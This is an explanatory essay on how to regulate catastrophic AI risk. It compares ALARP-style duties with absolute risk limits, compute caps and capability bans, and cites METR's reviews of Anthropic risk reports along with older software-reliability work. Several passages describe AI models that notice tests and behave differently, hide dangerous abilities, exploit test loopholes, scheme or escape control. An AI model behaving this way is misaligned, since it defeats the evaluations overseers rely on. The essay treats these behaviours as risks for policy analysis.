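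Copies of one model are not independent either. They share the same flaws, so a new situation that makes one of them dangerous could affect all of them on the same day. Developers also replace their models every few months, and each replacement weakens the case for relying on the earlier models' record. Reactor engineers can test a shutdown system by simulating 30,000 emergencies, but nobody can run 30,000 trials of how AI affects a whole civilisation.

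### The arguments of 1993

Software engineers reached similar conclusions when computers began to fly airliners. American aviation guidance allowed failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined whether anyone could show that software met this limit. By the rule of three, showing it would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single computer.

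Engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the outputs. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli replied that nobody could assume independence. In an earlier experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written programs had failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, apparently because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Testing whether two particular versions fail independently to the required degree takes about as long as testing the whole system, so the method saves no time.

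AI developers also stack safeguards. Suppose that a model's training, an input filter and a monitor each miss one dangerous request in 100. If the misses are independent, all three safeguards miss the same request once in a million dangerous requests. But the people making these requests look for tricks that defeat all three, and if one request in 1,000 uses such a trick, the combined failure rate is about a thousand times higher.

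Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London made a broader argument in *Validation of ultrahigh dependability for software-based systems* (1993). They asked what a rational person should believe after watching a system work for a time t without failing. For someone who starts with no useful opinion about its failure rate, the chance that it will work for a further time s is

t ÷ (t + s).

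A period without a catastrophe gives only even odds of another equally long one. Four years have passed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 without AI causing a global catastrophe. On its own, that record would support an 80% chance of getting through one more year. A 99.99% chance would require a record of 9,999 years.

This does not forecast a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe next year. Hardly anyone thinks the chance is that high, because people have other grounds for confidence, such as what they know about the limits of current models. Littlewood and Strigini's point is that such confidence rests almost entirely on those other grounds. They considered several kinds of further evidence, including good development methods, experience with similar products and mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, and found them valuable but too weak to support figures like one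 in a billion. Proof, for instance, cannot show that the specification itself is right. They concluded that society should be wary of building systems that need such reliability to be safe.

Butler, Finelli, Littlewood and Strigini argued that nobody could show such reliability in advance. Aircraft software has since built up a good record over many millions of flights, but that does not refute their argument. Airlines could also build up this record because even a terrible crash leaves people alive to investigate it.

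Calculation can't fully replace the missing record, because the calculation may be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this argument in *Probing the improbable* (2010), about a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. Suppose a safety argument puts the risk from an AI system at 1 in 800 billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000. That is within a limit of 1 in 10,000 but 8 million times a limit of 1 in 800 billion, and refining the original calculation would not help. No realistic safety argument could therefore show that a system meets the stricter limit. Showing that it meets the looser one would be demanding but is at least conceivable.

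### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is probably the most detailed public argument by a developer that its models are safe enough. Its case about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, is a chain of claims that each have their own evidence. One claim is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Another is that if it did exist, Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent the catastrophic harm.

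These words are too vague to compare with a numerical limit. Suppose that "somewhat likely" means 60%, that "very unlikely" means 1 in 100 a year, and that the misaligned model would always cause a catastrophe if nobody stopped it. The risk is then

1/100 × 0.4 = 1 in 250 a year,

or 40 times the looser limit. If "very unlikely" means 1 in 10,000, the risk is 1 in 25,000 and the model passes.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"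 and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The argument that a system is safe because its abilities are limited gets weaker with each more capable model. Similarly, an industrial plant may be safe today because its tanks are nearly empty, but that gives little reason to approve filling them. The doubt about detection is an even more serious problem for enforcing a limit, because a method that would produce the same result whether the risk was low or high can't show that it is low.

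The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude from the public version alone.

METR's earlier reviews show how much the conclusions have rested on short records and doubtful tests. In March, METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the public had used the model for several weeks without a major incident (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has run for several weeks without an incident has an even chance of running for several more without one. METR had other evidence, but it also warned that some of Anthropic's alignment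 tests might be less informative because models can notice that they are being tested. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low.

Checking a capability threshold can be difficult too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR saw extensive private data for a related study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The published version discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.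 METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to stop its models from helping with known chemical and biological weapons, and changed its earlier rating of that risk. It also raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". A company that calculated its risk assuming the filters worked would have had the wrong figure for those eleven months.

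Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is too early to talk about verifying companies' safety claims because the claims are too imprecise to confirm or disprove (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training has taught the model to do well on those tests. Cotra also doubts that anyone can confidently limit the risk even for the next few months, because AI that improves AI might suddenly produce much more powerful systems. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence, so that other scientists can judge it and competing companies can copy the methods that work. This will be hard while companies treat that evidence as trade secrets, as the evidence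 missing from METR's November study shows.

### Using a risk threshold to inform a decision

If nobody can show that a system meets a numerical limit, regulators could abandon the idea or give the number a smaller part. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend the smaller part. They accept that a limit on risk is the ideal test in principle, since risk is what people care about. A model's abilities are only a proxy for it, and the amount of computing power used in training is a cruder proxy. But abilities are easier to measure, so they suggest working from one to the other:

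1. Decide which harms the threshold covers and how likely they may be.
2. Model the steps by which an AI system could lead to those harms.
3. Find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would pass the threshold, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.
4. Test models against that level of ability when deciding whether to train or release them.

American nuclear regulators use risk thresholds in a similarly indirect way, to decide which safety measures are adequate.

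Koessler and colleagues argue for starting with a risk threshold rather than with a model's abilities. A company that has committed to a number in advance finds it harder to persuade itself that a valuable model's risk is acceptable once the model is ready. A common number also helps direct safety spending to the largest risks and leaves developers free to replace old safeguards with better ones. However, a threshold gives companies an incentive to produce low risk estimates, and setting one requires difficult judgements about how to weigh harms against benefits.

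Koessler and colleagues conclude that for now a risk threshold should inform decisions without determining them. This is sensible given the state of the evidence, but it means the threshold is not an absolute limit. A company whose risk estimate was ten times the threshold could still proceed if other considerations seemed strong enough. They also treat the cost of safeguards as a factor in setting the acceptable level of risk, so feasibility can affect the threshold before anyone tests a model. They would give risk thresholds more authority as estimates improve, and they regard governments as the most legitimate bodies to set them.

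Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend setting "good, not perfect" thresholds now instead of waiting for better estimates. They agree that calculations about rare or unprecedented catastrophes often produce a very wide range rather than a clear line, and they recommend adding a safety margin for unknowns and erring on the side of safety. They would also require developers to show that a system is safe, much as British law makes an employer prove that nothing more was reasonably practicable.

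As with a chemical plant, the margin between the estimated risk and the limit has to be at least as large as the likely error in the estimate. The less people understand a system, the larger that margin has to be, so a system that nobody understands would fail. Koessler and colleagues would instead treat poor understanding as a reason to give the estimate less weight.

Raman and colleagues also define intolerable risk more broadly, to include severe harm to human rights, inequality, economic loss and unwelcome changes to society's values, as well as deaths. They argue that a focus on spectacular misuse neglects slower damage, such as discrimination by systems that millions of people depend on. That is a fair criticism of company frameworks, but no figure derived from HSE's limits on deaths could apply to such harms, and an inspector would struggle to decide when a change in values had become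 intolerable. A ban on particular uses, as in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, seems to suit these harms better than a numerical limit.

### Turning a limit into things people can measure

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, keep the limit binding and try to make it testable. A regulator, or the company if there is no regulator, first sets a risk tolerance, a level of risk the company must not exceed. The company then translates the tolerance into the paired rules that Stelling and colleagues looked for in company frameworks. Each rule has a "key risk indicator", usually the model's performance on chosen tasks, and a "key control indicator" for the safeguards. Any two of the tolerance, the danger level and the required safeguards determine the third.

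An invented example shows how. Suppose the tolerance for a catastrophic attack with an engineered virus is 1 in 10,000 a year. Experts estimate that 20 people a year will try to get a model's help with such an attack, and that each would have a 1 in 50 chance of succeeding if the model helped. Without safeguards, the model would lead to 20 × 1/50 = 0.4 attacks a year on average. The safeguards may therefore fail against no more than

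(1/10,000) ÷ 0.4 = 1 in 4,000

of these people. If the model were less capable, and gave each person only a 1 in 5,000 chance, the safeguards could fail against 1 in 40.

This makes testing much more practical. By the rule of three, a company could support a failure rate of at most 1 in 4,000 with 12,000 independent attempts to defeat the safeguards, all unsuccessful. That test is large but feasible, unlike a wait of 30,000 years. The result still depends on the experts' uncertain estimates. If 200 people a year try instead of 20, the safeguards have to be ten times better. The testers also have to be as skilled and persistent as real attackers, and one successful trick posted online could make thousands of earlier failed attempts irrelevant.

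Campos and colleagues suggest using a structured survey of experts to choose the danger tests. For example, the experts might identify which hacking task a model would have to perform before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. A score on that task would then indicate something definite about risk, unlike most AI benchmark scores. They also recommend doing most of the work before the final training run, so that once the model is finished, the company only has to measure it and look for dangers missed earlier.

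Their rule would halt the equivalent of plant C. They observe that few safeguards exist against the worst risks, so a company would often have to limit the model's abilities instead. They warn that without a stated tolerance, risk can keep rising as models improve and safeguards fall behind.

The proposal by Campos and colleagues has two weaknesses. One of their illustrative tolerances is a 10% yearly chance that a model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure, which would be extremely lenient if the damage killed many people. They also let a company depart from the norms of other industries if it justifies the departure, for instance with a cost-benefit analysis. A company that set its own tolerance this way could bring back the cost considerations that an absolute limit is supposed to exclude.

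The method works best for misuse, because testers can imitate human attackers. It is much harder to apply to a model that might resist control. Nobody has a reasonable estimate of how often such a model would try to resist, and a model that recognises a test may behave well during 12,000 trials and differently afterwards.

### Asking companies to publish their estimates

Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that companies should publish numerical risk estimates even if they are guesses. The paper is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for many years. The three writers reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as of early 2025 and found that none set out a way to put probabilities on the risks or allowed properly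 for tests that miss a dangerous ability.

A capability test shows the least a model can do. A model that fails a dangerous task may still be able to do it, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way or the model may have hidden its ability. Collman and colleagues complain that companies treat the result as a maximum. They also object that the companies' frameworks list foreseeable dangers and deal with them one at a time, without estimating the total risk. Anthropic's policy, for example, left out the danger of extremely persuasive AI because the company did not yet understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues see poor understanding as a reason to assign a larger risk, whereas leaving a danger out in effect counts its risk as zero. British engineers make a similar mistake when they compare the risk of one accident with a limit meant for a whole site.

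The critics want each company to publish its estimate of the total risk, how reliable it thinks its safeguards are, how much remaining risk it will accept, and how it reached each figure. They expect honest figures to show that the work is too dangerous to continue, and they suspect that companies don't publish them for this reason, though that is speculation. Companies could also reasonably fear that a rough guess would look more exact than it was, as HSE did when it warned readers not to take "one in a million" literally. Some of the criticism is also out of date, since Anthropic now publishes long risk reports and lets outsiders review them, although it still states the main claims in words rather than numbers.

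Publishing a guess would let outsiders see where they disagree, though it would not satisfy Littlewood and Strigini, because writing a number down does not make it better supported. If Anthropic wrote that "very unlikely" meant 1 in 1,000, METR could say whether the evidence supported that figure, and ministers could compare it with the 1 in 10,000 they tolerate for a chemical works.

Collman and colleagues would stop any project whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits. This is a utility-based test with no upper limit on risk, so a developer who sincerely expected AI to cure most diseases could use it to justify a 1 in 100 chance of extinction. Campos and colleagues propose a risk tolerance instead. If a regulator set it at 1 in 10,000, it would rule out the same project whatever the expected benefits.

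## How to choose between the two models for AI

A fixed risk tolerance would stop some AI projects that weighing risks against benefits would allow, so lawmakers have to decide which test comes first. Experience in other industries suggests six conditions that affect how well each model works.

| Condition | Feasibility-based duty | Absolute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Settled good practice | Essential as a starting point | Not needed |
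| Measurable risk | Useful | Essential for a limit on risk, but not for a ban on a use or a capability |
| Reversible harm | Important, because standards improve after accidents | Not needed |
| Consent of the people at risk | Makes the remaining risk easier to justify | Not needed |
| A company whose account outsiders can check | Essential, because the company knows most about costs and options | Essential for a limit on risk, less so for a ban that inspectors can test |
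| No rival who will do the same thing anyway | Important, because rivals make delay more expensive | Important, because rivals outside the law can undo its effect |

### How AI measures up

AI has little settled good practice. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compare safety cases for frontier AI with those in older industries. Car makers and energy companies can derive their safety requirements from established standards and regulations, but AI developers cannot yet. AI companies also respond differently when a model reaches a capability threshold. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some stop the release, while others add more safeguards.

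Whether anyone can measure the risk depends on the harm. A hospital can count how often an AI system misreads a scan, but nobody can do the same for a loss of human control over AI, because it has no relevant history.

AI harms also vary in how reversible they are. If a chatbot misleads a bank's customer, the bank can refund the customer and the developer can correct the fault. But nobody can reverse an engineered pandemic, or recall a dangerous model that thousands of people have downloaded. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, reports that company frameworks typically focus on severe and irreversible risks and set thresholds at which a company may pause.

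Catastrophic risks from AI fall on everyone, including people who choose not to use chatbots, just as the chemical plant's risks fall on its neighbours. Most people have less say than those neighbours, because they live in countries with no authority over the developer.

Checking a developer's account is hard. Companies often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and Ziosi and colleagues say that outsiders know far less about decisions on internal use than about public releases. Tests don't fully solve this problem. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

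AI also fails the condition about rivals, since several companies in at least two countries are building similar models.

The choice of model therefore depends on the harm. A duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable suits harms that are frequent, measurable and reversible, such as bad advice or ordinary fraud. For catastrophes, AI lacks almost everything that such a duty relies on, but it also lacks the reliable estimates needed to enforce a numerical limit.

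### The case for a feasibility-based duty

A feasibility-based duty can improve safety before anyone has a trustworthy figure for the total risk. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a training method meant to reduce scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from the people who run it. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, presented the method as a way to reduce scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Nobody knows how to convert those percentages into a yearly risk of catastrophe, but an inspector could still ask another developer why it had not adopted the method.

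The duty also becomes stricter as safety methods improve. For example, developers can remove dangerous material from the text they use to train a model. Ziosi and colleagues report early evidence that this can leave a model with a lasting lack of knowledge about complex subjects in science and engineering, though it works less well against simpler faults such as abusive language. A general duty would cover this method as soon as it became reasonably practicable, without a new law, whereas a detailed rule written before the evidence appeared would not have mentioned it.

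Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, list conditions under which regulators should ask developers for a safety case, an argument that a system is safe, instead of giving them specific rules. The conditions are that it is hard to specify in advance what will work, that developers know much more than regulators, and that there are only a few developers, all able to afford the cost. Buhl and colleagues think these conditions probably hold for frontier AI. They accept that safety cases may be long, technical and partly secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a regulator is too lenient. There is also little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

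A third advantage is that people keep the benefits of a technology while its safety improves. A developer that has taken every reasonable precaution can release its model, and doctors and scientists can start using it. However, under the British test, the cost of a precaution includes the developer's lost profit but not the value of the model to everyone else.

The main weakness of the reasonably practicable model is that nobody has to say how much risk is too much. Some companies decline to state a risk tolerance because the science is immature. Stelling and colleagues reply that such a company will still operate with a risk tolerance, even if it doesn't state it.

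### Does ALARP solve the problem of unlimited severity?

Feakins and colleagues suggest that ALARP eases a problem peculiar to extreme risks. Engineers usually combine the probability of an accident with its severity. Human extinction seems infinitely severe, so even a negligible probability of it produces an infinite risk. On that reasoning, every model with any chance of causing extinction is equally unacceptable, however well its developer has controlled it. Under ALARP, a "risk owner" who finds that the burden of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit could "choose to deploy a system regardless".

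The benefit of a safeguard is the reduction in the probability of an accident multiplied by the accident's severity. If the severity is infinite, any safeguard that reduces the probability has infinite benefit, and no cost can be grossly disproportionate to it. ALARP would then require the developer to adopt every such safeguard, including keeping the model off the market.

Putting a finite value on extinction makes the test usable but still very strict. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, at £2 million each, the value of removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is

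8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × £2,000,000 = £16 billion.

With a disproportion factor of 10, a developer would have to spend up to £160 billion to remove that chance. If it expected to earn less than that from the model, and had no other way to remove the risk, it would have to give up the release. ALARP also becomes more demanding as the possible accident becomes more severe, because HSE tells its staff that the disproportion must then be greater before an operator can refuse a measure.

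Before applying ALARP, the British regulator, HSE, also asks whether anyone may run the risk at all. It considers gross disproportion only if the answer is yes, so it does not apply that test above its upper limit. Its withdrawn circular on major hazards said that "ALARP cannot be demonstrated" above that limit, and a draft of its cost-benefit principles, in a document from the pipeline operators' association UKOPA (2004), takes the same position. An extremely severe outcome is a reason to spend longer on whether the risk may be run at all.

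That step still applies without a reliable probability. Holmes wrote that the framework's three risk categories apply whether or not anyone can quantify the risk. A regulator could therefore judge that a model belongs in the unacceptable region without calculating its risk, much as Parliament can ban a chemical.

Feakins and colleagues are right that a rule against any chance of catastrophe would be unworkable, since almost anything might contribute to one. HSE deals with this by calling the smallest risks broadly acceptable. Feakins and colleagues also want regulators, users and developers to decide together how much remaining risk to tolerate. If that decision comes first, the argument fits the doctrine. Otherwise, the developer decides both what is practicable and whether the result is safe enough.

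The sample safety case in the paper has the same gap. Its main claim is that the AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", but the supporting arguments are meant to show that developers have controlled the dangers as thoroughly as possible. If nobody knows how to make a model safe, the main claim could be false even if all the supporting arguments are true.

### The case for an absolute limit

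Defenders of an absolute limit base their argument on irreversible harm. Feasibility-based regulation improves partly by learning from disasters. Buhl and colleagues recount, for example, that safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question whether following design rules was enough. Nobody could learn from a catastrophe that ended or permanently weakened civilisation, so the standard has to be right before one happens.

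Their second argument is that the people in danger have not agreed to the risk. Britain tolerates ten times as much risk for workers as for people living nearby, partly because workers have some choice. An AI catastrophe would also kill people who have never used AI and gain nothing from it. Even if a country's voters accept the risk on its behalf, their government cannot consent for the rest of the world.

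The third argument is that competition reduces what counts as practicable. The cost of a precaution includes the cost of delay, which is higher when rivals are close. Suppose a safeguard would take three months to build and would prevent harm worth £100 million. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer must accept a cost of up to £1 billion. If it has no close rival, the delay postpones some income and costs £200 million, so the duty requires the safeguard. If a rival is about to release a similar model, the delay costs £3 billion in lost customers, so the developer may leave the safeguard out even though its model is just as dangerous.

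A regulator could correct for some of this by judging cost across the whole industry, as American courts do for workplace limits. If every company had to build the safeguard, none would lose customers to the others, and the cost would fall back towards £200 million. This correction works only for companies the regulator has the power to regulate.

### Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

The best-known call for an absolute limit is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until both most scientists agree that developers can proceed safely and keep control, and the public strongly supports the project. The statement's website has shown 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

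The two conditions address the problems of irreversibility and consent. The first also reverses the role of feasibility in ALARP. A developer can go ahead under ALARP if nobody knows how to make a model safer, but under the statement that ignorance is the reason for the ban, which can be lifted only once somebody has solved the problem.

In its announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute accuses companies of proceeding without "broad public consent". In its own polling, 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo, according to the blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. A campaign's own poll is weak evidence of what people would accept after a full debate, though the gap is large.

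The statement does not explain how an inspector would recognise superintelligence before anyone had built it. A law could limit computing power instead. One detailed proposal would forbid training any model with more than 10²⁷ calculations, or running one at more than 10²⁰ calculations a second, until governments agreed to raise the caps. Below the caps, requirements would depend on whether a model was highly autonomous, general and intelligent. A model with all three properties would need approval before training and a guarantee that the risk of major harm was below an authorised level. Its developer would be liable for harm even if they had not been careless.

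Computing power is a rough guide to ability, and the relationship changes. Researchers have found that the computation image-recognition programs needed for the same performance fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ calculations today would take about 6 × 10²⁵ in three years. To keep out the same model, governments would have to cut the cap on computation to about a sixteenth of its level.

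### Can anyone verify a limit?

A cap on computing power is easier to check than a limit on the probability of extinction, which nobody can measure directly. The cap is therefore much less open to the critics' objection that a limit is pointless if nobody can check it. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced ones. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls this supply chain a significant source of leverage for anyone trying to restrain AI development. Chip makers could also build in a lock that stops a large cluster unless it regularly receives permission to continue.

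Regulators can also place the burden of proof on the developer, who must then show that a model is safe enough before proceeding. Regulators don't have to show that the model is dangerous, but some safe models go unreleased because nobody can prove they are safe.

Verification is also a problem under a feasibility-based duty. An inspector has to find out whether a safeguard works and what it would cost, and much of that information comes from the developer. If models behave differently during tests, the evidence is doubtful under both systems. The systems differ in who bears the risk of a mistake. Under a feasibility-based duty, the public bears it if a safeguard turns out not to work, while under a limit with the burden of proof on the developer, the developer loses money if a safe model fails the test.

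### If others will build it anyway

Opponents of a limit also argue that if one company stops, another will build the same model. Companies express this idea through marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that already posed by competitors' models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks explicitly or implicitly compared their models' risk with that of competitors' models. Under Meta's framework, a model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. If two companies had equally dangerous models, neither would count as critical under that definition.

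Measuring the risk a model adds is reasonable in itself. Anyone can already look up dangerous information in a library, so regulators want to know what a model adds beyond that. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concludes that a downloadable model adds very little risk if it only copies abilities that are already cheap and easy to find. European transport regulators use a related rule, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art.

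The problem is the choice of baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous models or their competitors' models. When the baseline moves, total risk can rise unnoticed, which they call a "boiling frog" dynamic. Raman and colleagues warn that this risk could grow exponentially, as in the earlier example where each release added 10%.

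If risk keeps rising steadily, it will eventually exceed any fixed limit. Suppose society sets a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year on the combined risk from all AI models. Six developers each think a model that adds 1 in 50,000 a year adds too little to matter, since that is a fifth of the ceiling. Each releases two such models a year, and people keep using the old ones.

| Time | Models in use | Total yearly risk | Multiple of the ceiling |
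|---|---|---|---|
| After each developer's first release | 6 | 1 in 8,300 | 1.2 |
| One year | 12 | 1 in 4,200 | 2.4 |
| Three years | 36 | 1 in 1,400 | 7.2 |
| Five years | 60 | 1 in 830 | 12 |

The sixth model takes the total risk above the ceiling, even though every developer could truthfully say that its latest model had added only 1 in 50,000. If each model adds a risk of a, a ceiling of L allows only about L/a models. Raising the ceiling to 1 in 1,000 would therefore delay the breach only until the 51st model, a little over four years in.

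*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. A fixed early baseline would reveal a slow rise in each model's danger. It would not reveal the breach in the table, because each of those models adds little risk even when compared with the technology of 2023, so somebody also has to add up the risks. For loss of control, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that there is no baseline without AI, so a comparison with competitors is likely to be the only one available.

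Companies that compare themselves with rivals say that stricter safeguards would make little difference once a less careful company has released a similar model. Williams and colleagues show that this is true only under certain conditions. For misuse, it is true only if attackers know which model has the weakest safeguards, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from combining it with others.

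The earlier example of an engineered virus shows why switching matters. Twenty people a year seek a model's help, and each has a 1 in 50 chance of succeeding if the model helps. They are spread evenly over four developers, whose safeguards each fail once in 1,000 attempts. The yearly number of attacks is

20 × 1/50 × 1/1,000 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500.

One developer then releases a model whose safeguards fail one time in ten, and the five attackers using it raise the total risk to about 1 in 97. The other three developers relax their safeguards until they fail one time in twenty, which still leaves them stronger than the first developer's. The total risk rises again, to 1 in 40. If all twenty attackers had already moved to the weakest model, the total risk would have been 1 in 25 whatever the other three developers did, and those developers' argument would have been correct.

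The argument is weaker for loss of control, because each badly controlled model is a separate source of danger. Williams and colleagues point out that two models, each with a 1% chance of escaping control, pose nearly twice the risk of one, even before accounting for interactions between them.

Judging a company by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to the total, has a perverse effect because the company looks safer as its rivals become more reckless. A commenter on the forum post *Marginal risk is BS* says that with three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. The post's author replies with an example of three developers who each have an independent 80% chance of causing disaster. The total risk is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%, and it would be 96% without one of them, so each adds only 3.2 percentage points. If each had a 10% chance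 instead, the total would be 27.1% and each would add 8.1 points.

Older industries seldom accept this excuse. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. They also describe a worker who breathed asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some countries would hold all five liable. The original forum post similarly describes a laboratory with a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic. Equal carelessness at other laboratories would not justify keeping it open.

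Another person in the same discussion raises a better argument, which some developers hold. These developers believe that their taking part in AI development improves the odds of a good outcome, for example because they do more safety research than their rivals. That could be true, but a company should not be the only judge of its own net effect.

A national limit can stop a race between companies in one country, but it cannot bind a foreign rival. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats this international problem as the hardest, and is fairly pessimistic even about domestic rules. If a foreign developer will certainly build an equally dangerous model on the same day, a national ban adds little safety. If the ban delays the first dangerous model by two years, or makes an agreement easier to negotiate, it could add a great deal. The race objection is therefore a good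 reason to seek an international agreement on a limit, but a weaker reason to go without a national limit until then.

### The benefits a limit would give up

A ban on the most capable AI could delay medicines, cheaper energy and scientific discoveries. Suppose that the forbidden models would save 500,000 lives a year and that the ban lasts four years. It then costs 2 million lives. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, so the ban saves more lives than it costs if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than

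2 million ÷ 8 billion = 1/4,000.

The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5%, 200 times as high, for the chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. At that level of risk, even a modest improvement in safety would justify the delay. But if researchers learn nothing useful during the four years, the ban leads to 2 million deaths and only postpones the danger.

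Supporters of a ban reply that people could keep most of the benefits. The Future of Life Institute distinguishes superintelligence from AI tools, which it thinks could greatly improve health and prosperity. Models that specialise in protein design or medical scans would remain legal. It is hard to know how much they could achieve on their own, since a more general system might find cures that specialised tools would miss.

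Someone dying of an incurable disease might reasonably accept a larger risk than a healthy person. But the exemption that radiation law gives patients does not carry over to AI, because a patient cannot accept the risk of extinction without imposing it on everyone else.

### A ceiling with ALARP beneath it

Lawmakers can combine the two models. Model X, an invented AI version of plant C, shows how three combinations would work. It can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, and it would also speed up the search for new drugs. Its developer has added every known safeguard, but the estimated chance that somebody will use it to start a pandemic with a million deaths is still 1 in 2,000 a year. The legal limit for such an attack in this example is 1 in 10,000 a year. That is lenient, since the British line for industrial accidents would allow a million deaths only once in 100 million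 years.

Under ALARP alone, the developer could release Model X unless withholding it counted as a reasonably practicable measure. A ceiling would prohibit the release regardless of profit or medical value.

The developer can still build something else. Suppose that it trains a new model without the virology texts, and the risk falls to 1 in 20,000. The new model is within the ceiling, so ALARP now applies. A monitoring system for £30 million a year would reduce the risk to 1 in 40,000 and save an average of

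1,000,000 × (1/20,000 − 1/40,000) = 25 lives a year.

At £2 million each, that is worth £50 million, so the developer must install the system. The absolute limit rules out the first model, and the duty to reduce risk further where reasonably practicable makes the second model safer than the limit requires.

Under this design, a developer that stands to lose billions will look for reasons to revise its risk estimate from 1 in 2,000 down to 1 in 10,000. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the safety margin in the EU Code of Practice should cover later improvements in a model's abilities, tests that miss some of what it can do, and safeguards that users get round. If the margin is a factor of ten, the estimate has to be 1 in 100,000 or lower, and even the new model fails.

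Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case in which a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million or higher of causing 1,000 or more deaths is unacceptable. This ceiling is a hundred times stricter than the British line for the same number of deaths. Developers could choose their own methods and evidence, but could not argue that the ceiling was too expensive to meet. Model X would exceed the ceiling by a factor of at least 5,000.

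### A ban defined by capability

The law could instead forbid the release of any model that can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. Inspectors would give Model X to beginners under controlled conditions, with harmless substitutes for the real materials, and compare their results with those of beginners who had only the internet. Model X would fail, but the version without virology knowledge would probably pass. Nobody would have to estimate how many terrorists there are or how often safeguards fail, or consider the developer's profit or its rivals' plans.

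A ban of this kind can be both too broad and too narrow. It would still forbid Model X if somebody invented a perfect safeguard, unless the lawmaker changed the rule. It would also allow a model with a dangerous ability the law did not mention, such as an unusual talent for manipulating people. And a model that recognised the test might hide the ability being tested.

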